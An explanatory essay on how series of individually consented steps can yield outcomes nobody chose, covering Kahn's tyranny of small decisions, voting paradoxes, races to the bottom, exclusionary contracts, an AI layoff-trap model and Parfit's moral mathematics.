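# When each step has consent and the cumulative outcome does not

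## Agreeing to each step and agreeing to the result

People sometimes agree freely to every choice in a series and end up with a result that none of them chose. Economists call one form of this the tyranny of small decisions, after a 1966 article by Alfred Kahn, an economist at Cornell University in Ithaca, New York. The loss of Ithaca's passenger trains first suggested the idea to him.

Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* describes a railway that was the only reliable way in and out of a town because it ran all year in any weather. It was also slow and uncomfortable, so when conditions were good people drove, flew or took the bus. Fares stopped covering the cost of the service, and the company shut it down in May 1959, according to Futility Closet. The commuters were dismayed. They had decided against the train one trip at a time, but nobody had asked them whether they wanted to lose the line.

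Kahn attributed this to a mismatch of scale. Each traveller decided about one trip, and the company added up those trips to decide, more or less permanently, about the whole service. Each choice of a car over a train therefore made it very slightly less likely that there would be a train to choose later, though no traveller had reason to think that his own trip would settle the matter. Kahn argued that if a hundred consumers each choose some option, and the market turns their choices into one decision a hundred times as large, the same hundred would not necessarily have voted for the large decision. They may suffer from the "narrowness of the contexts" in which they choose.

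Kahn also proposed a test, which was to ask each resident how much he would have pledged per year, in prepaid tickets, to keep the trains. The closure was a market failure to the extent that the pledges exceed what residents had spent on tickets. In an invented example, a thousand residents each spend $20 a year on tickets but would have pledged $50, and the service costs $40,000 a year to run. Ticket sales bring in $20,000, so the line closes, although pledges of $50,000 would have kept it open. It is harder to say whether Ithaca was in this position, because Kahn's evidence for the size of the pledges was introspection, and pledges larger than past spending might still not have covered the running costs.

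### Consent, preference and the other terms

A *step* here is one choice, contract or permission in a series, judged on its own. The *cumulative outcome* is the situation that the whole series produces.

*Consent* is an act by which one person permits another to do something that would otherwise wrong the first. In an example from the University of Maryland's summary of a book on consent by the philosopher Hallie Liberto, a homeowner's consent turns what would have been trespass into a visit. Philosophers call this capacity a normative power because the person who has it can change what other people may do by choosing to. Consent also turns tattooing someone from a serious assault into a paid service, a change that IAI's *The limits of consent* calls "moral magic", borrowing the legal philosopher Heidi Hurd's phrase. In *Consent*, Dougherty (2021) says that consent releases the other person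 from a duty. Hardly anyone disputes that valid consent does this, according to *Consent and Normativity*. People disagree about what makes consent valid, for instance how informed, free and competent the person has to be.

Consent is different from preference. A woman who lends her brother the car while hoping he won't take it has consented to something she does not want. If she is pleased to find that a neighbour has mown her lawn without asking, she wanted something she had not consented to. With each trip, the Ithaca travellers expressed a preference for the car or the bus that day, but they do not seem to have given anyone permission for anything.

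In economics, a *Pareto improvement* is a change that makes at least one person better off and no one worse off. Such changes are rarer than the textbook use of the idea might suggest. Glick and Lozada, writing on the economic analysis of law, point out that a court can never offer one because a lawsuit always has a loser. An *externality* is an effect of a choice or contract on someone who was not party to it. *The Tyranny of Small Decisions*, a Living Economics teaching page on Kahn's idea, defines a harmful externality as an uncompensated cost that falls on third parties. Externalities can also be beneficial. In Ithaca, every ticket bought helped keep the line open for everyone else, who paid nothing for the help.

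Many series of agreed steps end badly for reasons unrelated to accumulation. Someone may have made threats or lied, or the parties may have started from an unjust position that left one of them unable to refuse. Injustice can also shape people's preferences. *Consent and the Formation of Preferences* (2026), a post on the Blog of the APA, describes people who come to want what their society demands of them because merely pretending would be risky, and people who, for lack of better information, have learned to think an unproductive life worthless. To most of us, consent based on such preferences seems less than fully effective. This section leaves out all these cases and covers what can still go wrong with the cumulative outcome even if every step, taken alone, is free, honest and fair.

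### The chain argument

There is a simple argument that nothing can, or at least that no one can end up worse off. Write x(0) for the state of affairs at the start, x(1) for the state after the first step, and so on up to x(n), the cumulative outcome. Suppose that people agree to a step only when they find it at least as good as no step. (This is already an idealisation, since people do consent to things out of kindness or duty.) If everyone agrees at every step, then:

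for every person i, and for every k from 0 to n − 1, i finds x(k+1) at least as good as x(k).

Suppose also that preferences are *transitive*, which means that they carry along a chain: if C is at least as good as B, and B as A, then C is at least as good as A. From x(1) being at least as good as x(0), and x(2) as x(1), it follows that x(2) is at least as good as x(0). Add x(3) in the same way, and continue until the series runs out. The conclusion is:

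every person i finds x(n) at least as good as x(0).

If someone also finds at least one step strictly better than not taking it, she finds the end strictly better than the start, and the whole series is a Pareto improvement. This reasoning is too elementary to call a theorem. Here is an example with three people and three steps, where a higher number means only that the person ranks the state higher.

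| | x(0) | x(1) | x(2) | x(3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 10 | 12 | 12 | 13 |
| Ben | 10 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
| Cem | 10 | 11 | 13 | 13 |

No figure falls from one column to the next, so no row can end lower than it began. Ben gains nothing from the first step and doesn't object to it. By the third step, all three are better off than at the start.

The argument depends on five conditions. Dropping any one of them is enough to break it.

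1. Everyone affected is asked. Add Dora, whom nobody consults and whose figures run 10, 8, 6, 4: the other three have agreed to everything, and she is worse off after every step.
2. Preferences are transitive. If they are not, Ada may prefer each state to the one before it and still prefer x(0) to x(3).
3. Each step's result is known. Ben accepts the third step expecting a 12 and gets an 8.
4. People and their preferences stay the same. By x(3) Cem has sold his house to a newcomer who never had the chance to compare x(3) with x(0), and who would have ranked it lower.
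5. Refusing a step leaves things as they were. If the others can go ahead without Ada and leave her at 7, she will accept a step that takes her from 12 to 9.

The table cannot show a failure of transitivity, because a row of numbers cannot rise at every step and finish lower than it started. Anyone who represents a person's preferences with such a row has already assumed the second condition, and it is easy to do this without noticing.

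The fifth condition is also easy to miss because it concerns what agreement is evidence of. When Ada says yes, she tells us that she prefers accepting to refusing. Her agreement is evidence that the new state is at least as good as the old one only if refusing would have kept the old one in place. Otherwise, she can lose at every step, going from 12 to 9 to 6, even if each agreement is fully voluntary and made for a good reason.

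In Ithaca at least three of the conditions failed. The travellers affected one another, since each unsold ticket slightly reduced everyone else's chance of finding a train running the following winter, and nobody consulted the others before driving. Nor did anyone know the result of a step. The effect of one trip on the survival of the line was too small to see, and no passenger could tell how many lost fares the company would put up with. And refusing would not have left things as they were: a loyal passenger who took the train on a fine day could not hold the service steady while everyone else drove. (That the closure was so hard to undo made these failures costlier, but it is a separate matter.)

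The ecologist William Odum extended Kahn's idea to the environment in 1982, and his cases mostly involve the first condition. Between 1950 and 1970, almost half of the marshland along the coasts of Connecticut and Massachusetts disappeared. No one planned this. Owners and local authorities converted hundreds of small tracts to other uses, one decision at a time, and the question of whether to keep the marshes never came up. Odum thought the public might well have chosen to preserve them. That is a guess about a vote that never took place, like Kahn's guess about the pledges. Better evidence is hard to get, because the problem in these cases is that nobody was asked the larger question.

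### Three different complaints about the result

A person who is unhappy with a cumulative outcome might object that it is worse than what she had at the start. She might agree that it is an improvement but object that an even better result was within reach. Or she might accept the result itself but object that nobody authorised it.

The chain argument answers the first of these complaints but has no bearing on the other two. If the five conditions hold and everyone agreed to every step, no one can truthfully say she ranks the end below the start. So if someone does rank the end below the start, and she agreed to each step because she found it at least as good as not taking it, one of the conditions must have failed, and the task is then to find out which.

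The argument compares x(n) only with x(0), so it doesn't answer the complaint about a missed alternative. In the table's example, a different first step might have led to a state y, which all three people rank at 15. The series would still rise from 10 to 12 or 13, and everyone would still agree to every step. If y remains available at x(3), they can move there in one more step. If the first step ruled out y, they are stuck with a result that is better than the start but worse than y for all three.

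A missed alternative need not be better for everyone. Suppose that at x(3), where Ada and Cem have 13 each, someone offers a state z in which Ben has 15, Ada 11 and Cem 12. Ada and Cem will refuse because they would lose by it. If someone had proposed z first, when all three had 10, they would all have accepted it, and Ben would later have blocked the move to x(3) for the same reason. So unanimous agreement at each step can lead to quite different results depending on which offer comes first, and whoever controls the order of the offers has a good deal of influence over the result without overriding anyone's refusal. Kahn's pledge test also falls under this complaint, because it compares the closure with a subscription service that no one ever offered the residents.

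The complaint about authority differs in that it does not depend on how good the result is. Medicine has the clearest examples. A patient whose surgeon operates despite her refusal can sue even if the operation leaves her healthier. In the United States, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, lack of informed consent can establish battery as well as negligence. The philosopher Jules Coleman made a parallel point about property in 1988, in a passage quoted at the head of the chapter *Consent* (2015). On the classical liberal view, a person who takes someone else's property has not respected the owner's rights, even if he compensates the owner in full. On the economic view that Coleman set against it, compensation can at least sometimes give the victim everything to which he was entitled. A reader who holds the economic view will think there is little left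 to complain of once the chain argument succeeds. On the liberal view, proving that someone is no worse off does not establish that he consented.

If everybody consented to every step, and the outcome consists only of those steps, anyone who says the outcome lacked consent must explain how. The explanation has to be that consenting to each of several acts may not amount to consenting to their combined result, for instance because the person never considered that result. Whether this is so depends on how much a given act of consent covers, and a general answer seems unlikely. The complaint looks stronger in some settings than in others. A patient's body is hers, and others need her permission to cut it. The travellers of Ithaca had an interest in the trains, but it is not obvious that they had a right to them. If they had none, the closure could be a misfortune for the whole town even though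 nobody needed the town's consent.

### Majorities in place of unanimity

The chain argument requires every person to agree to every step. Legislatures and referendums usually decide by majority, which removes even the modest guarantee about how the result compares with the start.

Brams, Zwicker and Kilgour (1998) showed in *The paradox of multiple elections* that majority votes on separate proposals can produce a combination that no voter chose. Suppose there are three voters and three proposals. The first votes yes, yes, no (YYN), the second yes, no, yes (YNY), and the third no, yes, yes (NYY). Each proposal passes by two votes to one, so the group enacts all three (YYY), although no one voted for all three. A draft of the article gives the same example with Democrats and Republicans competing for three offices.

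A group can pass a set of proposals without any member having voted for every one of them only if there are at least three proposals. Any two majorities of the same group share at least one member, so if two proposals pass, somebody voted for both, but three majorities need not share a member. Grandi (2014) builds a general result on this overlap in *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory*. The result applies when the number of voters is odd and every ballot respects some rule about which combinations make sense. If the rule can be broken down into requirements that each involve at most two proposals, the majority outcome will always respect it too. Otherwise, some sets of ballots will produce a majority outcome that violates it. In his budget example, three voters each know there is money for only two projects and vote for two, but the group approves three.

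The ballots record only a yes or a no, so nothing so far shows that anyone is worse off. Suppose each proposal gives each of its supporters a gain of 1 and its one opponent a loss of 3.

| | Proposal 1 | Proposal 2 | Proposal 3 | All three together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | yes, +1 | yes, +1 | no, −3 | −1 |
| Voter 2 | yes, +1 | no, −3 | yes, +1 | −1 |
| Voter 3 | no, −3 | yes, +1 | yes, +1 | −1 |
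| Result | passes 2–1 | passes 2–1 | passes 2–1 | everyone loses |

A majority gains from each step, but the three steps together leave every voter worse off than if the group had done nothing. If the opponent of each step lost 1 instead of 3, the same votes would leave every voter with a net gain of 1. Brams and colleagues caution that even if a winning combination is nobody's first choice, most voters would not necessarily prefer a different one.

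They also looked for the paradox in real votes. In November 1990 voters in Los Angeles county faced 28 statewide propositions, and records of about 1.8 million ballots survive. None of those voters had chosen the winning combination, but 28 propositions allow some 268 million combinations of yes and no, so nearly all of them were bound to get no votes. Three environmental bond issues on the same ballot make a fairer test because they allow only eight combinations. The winning one was yes, no, yes, which fewer than 6% of voters had chosen, putting it fifth of the eight. Yes to all three had 26% and no to all three had 25%. In the House of Representatives in 1993, President Clinton's budget and the North American free trade agreement both passed, though only 18% of members voted for both. Another 36% supported only the trade agreement and 32% only the budget. Outcomes with little direct support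 do seem to occur, even where there are few combinations. We cannot tell from the ballots whether these outcomes left people worse off.

A related paradox, which the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe described in 1976, comes closer to that question. *Condorcet Winners and Anscombes Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting* (2025) explains that a majority of voters can be unhappier with the results of a series of majority votes than they would have been with the opposite result on every issue. Grandi uses an example for a similar purpose that shows how this can happen. Two of five voters want all three proposals, and the other three voters want one each, a different one in each case. Every proposal passes by three votes to two. But the three voters who wanted only one proposal are a majority, and each has lost on two issues out of three. If the issues matter equally to them, they would have preferred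 all three proposals to fail.

Anscombe's paradox cannot occur if the winning side averages at least three quarters of the vote across the issues, a result that appears in *Computing the Best Policy That Survives a Vote* (2023). The paradox requires more than half of the voters to lose on more than half of the issues, so more than a quarter of all individual votes must be on the losing side. In the example with five voters, the winners average 60%. However, the result concerns only how many issues a voter wins, not how much each one matters to her. A voter who wins on nine small issues and loses on one that matters enormously to her may still be worse off than at the start.

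Requiring unanimity at each step gives the full guarantee, but it can also block changes that would benefit everyone. In the three-voter example, each proposal has an opponent, so all three fail. This is a good result when each opponent would lose 3, because the three proposals together would leave every voter worse off by 1. When each opponent would lose only 1, the package would leave every voter better off by 1, and unanimity still blocks it. A single vote on the package gets both cases right, since all three voters would reject it in the first case and accept it in the second. The converse of the chain argument therefore fails, because a result that everyone would accept may not be reachable through steps that everyone accepts.

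That suggests having people vote on whole combinations of proposals. Brams and colleagues consider letting voters approve as many combinations as they like or rank them all. They doubt that this would work for federal elections, where it is unclear what a vote for a combination would mean for the make-up of the Senate or the House, but they think it is more promising for legislatures and for referendums with a few related proposals. They warn that ranking more than about eight combinations burdens voters, and the Los Angeles ballot had 268 million. Someone also has to decide in advance which proposals belong together.

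## Races to the bottom and contracts that leave other people worse off

In the voting examples, the people who lost on a proposal had taken part in the vote. When two parties sign a contract, or a company changes the way it works, other people who are harmed often have no say. The chain argument's first condition then fails, and a series of steps can leave everyone worse off than at the start, even though each step benefited whoever took it.

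### The prisoner's dilemma and the race to the bottom

Two ferry companies, A and B, serve the same route with full crews. Either could save money by sailing with a smaller crew, lower its fares and win passengers from the other. The table gives invented yearly profits, with A's first.

| | B keeps a full crew | B cuts its crew |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps a full crew** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A cuts its crew** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

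If B keeps its crew, A earns 4 by cutting and 3 by not cutting. If B cuts, A earns 2 by cutting and 1 by not cutting. Cutting is therefore a dominant strategy, a choice that is better whatever the others do. B is in the same position, so both cut, and each earns 2 instead of the 3 it earned before. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, named after a story about two suspects. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both would get shorter sentences if both kept quiet than if both confessed.

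Taken as a series of steps, the race starts with profits of 3 for A and 3 for B. A cuts its crew, which its passengers accept for the lower fare, and profits become 4 and 1. B follows, and they become 2 and 2. Each company preferred taking its step to not taking it, but neither needed the other's permission, and B would have refused A's request. The fifth condition also fails, because once A has cut its crew, B cannot preserve the original situation by refusing to follow and would be left with a profit of 1.

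A *race to the bottom* is the same thing with more players: competition in which each party lowers a standard to gain on the others, until all have lowered it and none has gained. Suppose there are N companies, and a cut brings the company that makes it a gain of g but costs every company in the trade, itself included, an amount h. Cutting pays if g is greater than h. If all N companies cut, each ends up with g − Nh, which is a loss if g is less than Nh. The trap therefore exists whenever

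h < g < Nh,

and adding companies widens the range. (The ferry table is the case where N is 2, g is 3 and h is 2.) With ten companies, a gain of 5 and a cost of 1, the first company to cut is 4 ahead. Each later cut takes 1 away from it, the fifth brings it back to where it began, and after the tenth all the companies are 5 down. At no point would any of them have done better by holding out alone. John Stuart Mill saw the same difficulty in shortening working hours, and AI companies' safety pledges run into it too.

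A race can be good overall even if the racers regret it. Shops that undercut one another on price are in a prisoner's dilemma, and laws against price-fixing keep them in it for the benefit of customers. Passengers got the same crossing for less money if the ferries' extra crew did nothing useful, but they may be the main losers if the crew were there to launch the lifeboats. Judging the outcome requires considering how the steps affected everyone, not just the companies.

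Findings conflict on whether governments race in this way over labour standards. *A Race to the Bottom in Labor Standards?* (Ronald Davies and Krishna Chaitanya Vadlamannati, 2013) compared more than a hundred countries between 1985 and 2002 and found that when standards fell in other countries, a country's own standards tended to fall too. The link was stronger for the enforcement of labour law than for the law itself, and strongest among countries whose standards were already weak. *A Race to the Bottom?* (William Olney, 2013) found that weaker rules against dismissing employees attracted more foreign investment, and that countries undercut one another's rules.

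Layna Mosley and Saika Uno, in *Racing to the Bottom or Climbing to the Top?* (2007), found that developing countries with larger inflows of foreign direct investment tended to respect collective labour rights more, while those more open to trade tended to respect them less. Whether competition weakens labour rights may therefore depend on whether a country is competing for investment or for trade. Strict standards can also spread. The political scientist David Vogel called this the "California effect", after the state's strict limits on car emissions, which manufacturers met in order to sell there and which other places then adopted.

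A correlation between countries' standards is also limited evidence of a race, because it could also arise if governments copied each other's improvements or if a recession led many of them to relax enforcement in the same years. Olney's evidence is more direct, since a race requires a reward for cutting standards and he found one. Together, these studies make it likely that some races happen, especially in enforcement, but they don't support a general rule that competition drives standards to the minimum.

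### A discount for promising not to buy elsewhere

Nobody designed the ferry companies' trap, but *The Freedom to Contract and the Free-Rider Problem*, by the economist Zvika Neeman (1999), describes how one party can set such a trap on purpose by offering a large group a contract that each member has a reason to sign.

A monopolist sells to many buyers, and a rival might enter the market. Competition would lower the price, but the rival can cover its costs only if enough buyers are free to deal with it. The monopolist offers each buyer a small discount in return for a promise never to buy from anyone else. The contract also guarantees that a buyer who signs will always pay a little less than the monopolist's other customers. This makes signing look safe, because if the rival enters, the monopolist has to match its price for the buyers who didn't sign, and those who did sign pay that lower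 price minus their discount.

In an illustrative case there are 100 buyers who each want one unit, and the rival needs at least 40 of them. The monopoly price is 10, the competitive price is 6 and the discount is 0.1. The rival stays out if 61 or more sign. What a buyer pays depends on how many of the other 99 sign:

| Other buyers who sign | She pays if she refuses | She pays if she signs |
|---|---|---|
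| 59 or fewer | 6 | 5.9 |
| exactly 60 | 6 | 9.9 |
| 61 or more | 10 | 9.9 |

Signing saves her 0.1 in every case but one. The exception is when exactly 60 others sign, because her signature then keeps the rival out and costs her 3.9. A buyer who thinks this unlikely will sign. If all 100 reason the same way, they all sign, the rival stays away, and everyone pays 9.9. The monopolist has given up 10 in discounts to avoid a fall in price worth 400 to the buyers. It could give up even less by making the offer to only 61 buyers.

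The buyers each gained 0.1 compared with what they paid before. Their complaint is that they would have paid 6 if the monopolist had not been free to offer the contract. If the rival was already on its way, this is a loss rather than a missed alternative, because the buyers started with the prospect of a lower price and no longer have it. Each contract between the monopolist and one buyer reduced the other 99 buyers' chances of getting the lower price without their consent.

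Economists and lawyers associated with the University of Chicago had argued that such contracts could not be harmful. Richard Posner, in a passage that Neeman quotes, doubted that customers would help strengthen a monopoly without insisting on compensation for losing cheaper suppliers. This is close to the chain argument that people who agreed to something cannot have lost by it. Neeman replies that the monopolist only has to compensate each buyer for the difference her own signature makes, which is almost nothing in a large market, rather than for what the buyers lose together.

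### Why refusing is fragile

It is an *equilibrium* for all 100 buyers to sign the contract, which means that no single buyer could do better by changing her choice. In another equilibrium, exactly 40 buyers refuse and 60 sign, so the rival enters and everyone pays about 6. None of the 40 wants to sign, because her signing would keep the rival out and raise her own price to 9.9. Buyers do much better in this second equilibrium, so a defender of the contracts could argue that sensible buyers will reach it.

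Neeman's answer is that an outcome in which exactly 40 buyers refuse depends on each of them being sure that exactly 39 others will refuse. A buyer who suspects that only 35 others will refuse takes the discount, because her refusal would achieve nothing. If she suspects that 45 others will refuse, she also takes it, because they don't need her. The outcome in which everyone signs doesn't depend on such certainty, because a buyer who hears that a few others have refused still does better by signing.

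Neeman writes a person's payoff as f(a) if she refuses and f(a) + Δ if she signs, where a is the share of the group that signs, f is a shared benefit that shrinks as a rises, and Δ is the private reward for signing. He assumes that each person has a small chance of being someone who always refuses and a small chance of being someone who always signs. He proves that as the group grows, the probability that any ordinary member is decisive falls towards zero, whatever strategies people follow. In a larger group, the number of refusals can fall anywhere in a wider range, so it is less likely to land on the one value at which a particular person is decisive. Once the group is large enough, the only remaining equilibrium is the one in which every ordinary member signs.

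The more buyers there are, the smaller the discount needed to get them to sign. In the example, signing gains a buyer the discount d unless she is decisive, in which case it costs her 4 − d. If p is her chance of being decisive, signing is the better bet when d is greater than 4p. Suppose she thinks each of the other 99 buyers has a 60% chance of signing, which makes p about as high as it can be when the others decide independently. Then p is roughly 8%, and she should sign only for a discount of more than about 0.3. With 10,000 buyers and a rival that needs 4,000 of them, p falls to about 0.8%, and a discount of 0.04 is enough. So a hundred buyers could sometimes resist an offer of 0.1, although all of them signing is still an equilibrium, and ten thousand buyers would be much less likely to resist it.

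Neeman finds that letting the rival make offers of its own helps the buyers but can still leave them worse off than if the rival had entered. Suppose that keeping the rival out is worth 400 to the monopolist, while entry would be worth 100 to the rival and 400 to the buyers. Entry is then better overall, by 500 to 400. The rival needs only 40 buyers and can pay each of them up to 2.5. The monopolist can pay all 100 buyers up to 4 each, so it outbids the rival by offering slightly more than 2.5. The buyers now get a decent payment for their promise, but after deducting it they still pay about 7.5 instead of 6. They could chip in to raise the rival's offer, but each contribution would make so little difference that the original problem returns.

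### Promises not to join a union, and votes for sale

In the early twentieth century, some American employers hired only workers who promised not to join a union. Unions called these promises "yellow-dog contracts", saying that only a yellow dog would sign one. The Supreme Court upheld them in 1917, and Congress made them unenforceable in 1932. Neeman considers a gentler version, in which the employer offers union members' wages plus a small bonus to any worker who makes the promise.

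Suppose a firm has a thousand workers and each union member adds one cent to everybody's hourly wage. A worker who agrees to stay out of the union for a bonus of two cents an hour loses one cent and gains two. If all thousand sign, each gains two cents and loses ten dollars. Because this example has no threshold, no decisive group of workers can prevent this by refusing to sign, and in a large workforce everyone signs. The union can hardly outbid the employer, since it would have to raise the money from its members, which would make membership even less attractive. Neeman notes that in his simple model the contract only moves money from workers to the employer and wastes nothing. Waste arises when workers without a union stop investing in skills because they expect none of the gains.

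In his third case, every voter prefers policy A to policy B, and A needs a certain share of the votes to pass. A foreign corporation that prefers B offers a trivial sum for each vote. A voter who doesn't expect to be decisive loses nothing by selling, so in a large electorate everybody sells and B wins. Supporters of vote trading had argued that it would let people who care little about a result sell to people who care a lot. In this example the price doesn't measure how much people care. They all care, but they sell for almost nothing because no single vote is likely to change the result.

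Neeman claims only that freedom of contract can work against efficiency as well as for it, and that one has to look at the cases. He does not conclude that the law should forbid every contract with this structure, because almost anything people do in an economy leaves some third party worse off, and a rule against all such harm would forbid nearly everything. Exclusive contracts can have good uses, such as giving a manufacturer a reason to invest in its dealers. US courts weigh these benefits against the harm to competition. According to Landeo's *Exclusionary Vertical Restraints and Antitrust* (2015), a challenge generally fails unless the contracts close off some 30 to 40% of the market. The economist Kaushik Basu makes a related argument about large numbers of contracts that would each be harmless alone.

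### Exclusionary contracts in the laboratory

Boone, Müller and Suetens (2011), in *Naked exclusion in the lab*, tested whether real people would sign away a better price for a small payment. Their subjects were 198 students in Copenhagen, who played for money in groups of one seller and two buyers over twenty rounds, with changing partners. The instructions used neutral wording and did not mention a rival. If both buyers refused the seller's payment, each buyer earned 500 points, as if a cheaper rival had entered, and the seller earned 50. If either buyer accepted, the payoffs were set as if the rival had been kept out. Both buyers then earned 165, plus the payment for anyone who had accepted it, and the seller earned 500 minus what it paid out.

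The experiment had four versions, which differed in how the seller could make its offers.

| How the seller made its offers | Share of markets closed | Average payments when the market closed | Average earnings of the two buyers together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same offer to both, at the same time | 53% | 286 | 791 |
| Different offers, at the same time | 59% | 254 | 755 |
| One buyer after the other, first offer public | 81% | 248 | 658 |
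| One buyer after the other, first offer secret | 74% | 261 | 693 |

When both buyers got the same offer, it averaged 194 points, and only 35% of buyers accepted. More than half of the markets closed anyway, because one signature was enough. A buyer who refused 194 gave up a certain 359 for 500 if the other buyer also refused, or 165 if the other buyer signed. Refusing was the better bet only if she thought the other buyer was more than 58% likely to refuse. About 65% refused, so refusing was, on average, slightly better than accepting.

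Approaching the buyers in turn worked better for the seller. In theory, it should have worked every time and cost almost nothing. If the first buyer refuses, the seller can still offer the second buyer more than the 335 points he would gain from the rival's entry. The first buyer can see that the market will close either way, so she might as well accept a single point. In practice, the students playing first buyers almost never accepted offers of 35 points or less. Sellers seem to have expected this, because their first offers averaged more than 180. Boone and colleagues compare this behavior to the ultimatum game, in which one person proposes how to split a sum of money and the other often rejects a small share, even though rejection leaves both with nothing.

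So the evidence gives some support to the idea that buyers will close a market against themselves, but much less to the idea that they will do it for a trivial sum. It doesn't directly refute Neeman, because his result depends on each buyer having a tiny chance of being decisive. With two buyers, each was decisive whenever the other refused, which happened often. Smith (2011), in *An experimental study of exclusive contracts*, varied the number of buyers and found no significant effect on how often the seller succeeded. That counts a little against the view that larger groups are easier to exploit, though laboratory groups are far smaller than the crowds in Neeman's proof. She also found that exclusion was less likely when the seller needed a larger share of the buyers to sign, and when the buyers could talk to each other.

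Letting the buyers talk to each other did not always help, because the seller could respond to it. *Naked Exclusion* (Landeo and Spier, 2009) found that talking made exclusion less likely if the seller had to offer both buyers the same terms. A seller who could offer different terms tended to respond to buyers who talked by dividing them, paying one well and the other little or nothing. *Exclusive Dealing and Market Foreclosure* (Landeo and Spier, 2012) reported a later experiment in which the rival could also talk to the buyers, which made it easier for the buyers to agree to refuse the seller's offers.

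### The AI layoff trap

Talking can help in Neeman's market because a buyer wants to refuse if she trusts that enough others will refuse and knows that they need her. Talking should not help the ferry companies, because a company that trusts the other to keep its full crew has even more to gain by cutting its own. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) argues that firms deciding whether to replace workers with AI are in the same position as the ferry companies.

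In their model, N identical firms sell to the same customers, who include their own workers. Each firm chooses what share of its tasks to hand over to AI. A worker costs w per task and AI costs c, so the firm saves s = w − c on each task it automates. The worker it lays off loses her wage. She recovers a fraction η of it through a new job or through transfers such as wage insurance, and she would have spent a fraction λ of the rest on the firms' products. Each automated task therefore removes

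ℓ = λ(1 − η)w

from the sector's sales. The firms share those sales equally, so the firm that automated the task bears only ℓ/N of the loss, and its rivals bear the rest.

Suppose there are ten firms, and each can save 40 per task by replacing a worker paid 100 with AI that costs 60. If laid-off workers recover a quarter of their pay and would have spent 80% of the rest in the sector, each automated task reduces the sector's sales by ℓ = 0.8 × 0.75 × 100 = 60. The firm that automates the task bears a tenth of that loss, or 6, so it gains 34. If all ten firms do this, each saves 40 per task but loses 60 in sales. These invented figures satisfy the earlier inequality because 40 is between 6 and 60.

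So far every task has been equally easy to automate. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also allow for automation that gets harder as it goes on, with a number k that measures how quickly the difficulty rises. Leaving aside the cases where firms automate everything or nothing, each firm chooses to automate a share (s − ℓ/N)/k of its tasks. The share that would maximise the firms' combined profits is (s − ℓ)/k. The difference between them is

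ℓ(1 − 1/N)/k.

A firm with no rivals would bear the whole loss itself, so it would automate only as much as is best for it. The more competitors there are, the further firms automate beyond what would be best for them jointly. In one illustration, where AI costs 30% of the wage and the number of firms is very large, they automate twice that amount.

The firms in the model can foresee all this but automate anyway, because a firm loses the same amount from its rivals' layoffs whether or not it lays off its own workers. Even a chief executive who predicted the slump exactly would do better to automate, and a promise to hold back would mean little unless somebody could enforce it. A firm can cut jobs without the consent of its workers or of the rivals who lose customers as a result.

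Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas then test several remedies by asking whether each one would change what a firm gains from automating one more task.

| Remedy | What it does in the model | Does it remove the excess automation? |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Workers recover more of their pay, so each layoff destroys less demand | Partly |
| Universal basic income | Raises demand by the same amount whatever the firms do | No |
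| Tax on profits | Takes the same share of every profit, so the most profitable choice stays the same | No |
| Profit shares for workers | Returns some of the firms' profits to the sector as spending | Partly |
| Voluntary agreement among firms | Each firm gains by breaking it | No |
| Tax on each automated task | Charges a firm for the sales its rivals lose | Yes |

The tax that works equals ℓ(1 − 1/N), which is 54 in the ten-firm example. Replacing a worker would then save a firm 40 but cost it 6 in lost sales and 54 in tax, so the firm would keep the worker. An agreement among only some of the firms would reduce the excess but not remove it, because its members would still ignore the losses of the firms outside. A basic income would not change the firms' incentives, but it would cushion the people who lose their jobs, which may be the main reason for having one.

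These results come from a model and depend on assumptions that could easily fail. The model covers one sector and one period. Its most important assumption is that displaced workers lose income overall. If they moved into better-paid jobs, η would exceed 1 and the firms would automate too little. The basic version also assumes that the firms' owners spend none of their profits in the sector, and allowing them to spend some narrows the gap. The model counts money rather than goods, so it understates what consumers gain when AI raises output and lowers prices, as Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge.

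They suggest looking for falling profits in fragmented industries during mass layoffs, since we would normally expect a technology that cuts costs to raise profits. When they wrote in March 2026, layoffs had not reached the scale at which they would expect profits to fall. They say they have identified a weakness in how such markets work, not a crisis already under way.

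## Parfit's mistakes in moral mathematics

A buyer in Neeman's market who thinks only of what she pays signs because her signature will almost certainly change nothing. A buyer who also thinks of others could reason that if her signature changes nothing, it seems to concern only her and the monopolist, so she needs nobody else's agreement. In *Reasons and Persons*, the British philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) described five errors that make such reasoning attractive. He was writing about harming and helping rather than consent, but a person deciding whether to agree to something can make all five.

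### Shares, sets and small chances

Parfit argues that a person deciding whether to join a group effort should compare what will happen if she joins with what will happen if she doesn't. The first mistake he identifies is to count her share of what the group achieves instead. Suppose rising water has trapped a hundred miners, and the weight of four people on a platform would lift them out. Five people could go, but one of them could instead save ten other people on her own. If all five go and each claims an equal share, she credits herself with twenty lives, which looks better than ten. But the other four would have saved the miners without her, so ten people die who could have been saved. Now suppose only four people can go, and one of them could save fifty others alone. Her share of the miners is 25, so saving the fifty looks better, but if she leaves, the hundred miners die instead of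 the fifty.

In the market with 100 buyers, the 61st signature keeps the rival out and costs the buyers about 400 in total. A buyer's signature therefore causes the whole loss if exactly 60 others sign, and none of it otherwise. She would be mistaken to divide the loss equally among the 61 signers and put her part at 400/61, or about 6.6.

Shares can still be a sensible way to divide the cost of compensation after a harm. Shrader-Frechette (1987), in *Parfit and Mistakes in Moral Mathematics*, describes a Michigan case in which nobody could trace a victim's injury from the drug diethylstilbestrol to a particular manufacturer. The court charged each company according to its share of the market.

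The second mistake is to look only at the effects of single acts. Two men shoot a third at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him. Each can truthfully say that the victim would have died anyway, so if only the effects of his own act count, neither did anything wrong. Parfit found this absurd and concluded that an act that harms no one may still be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm someone. Now suppose that 81 buyers sign when 80 would have been enough to close the market. Together they closed it, though each can truthfully say that their own signature changed nothing.

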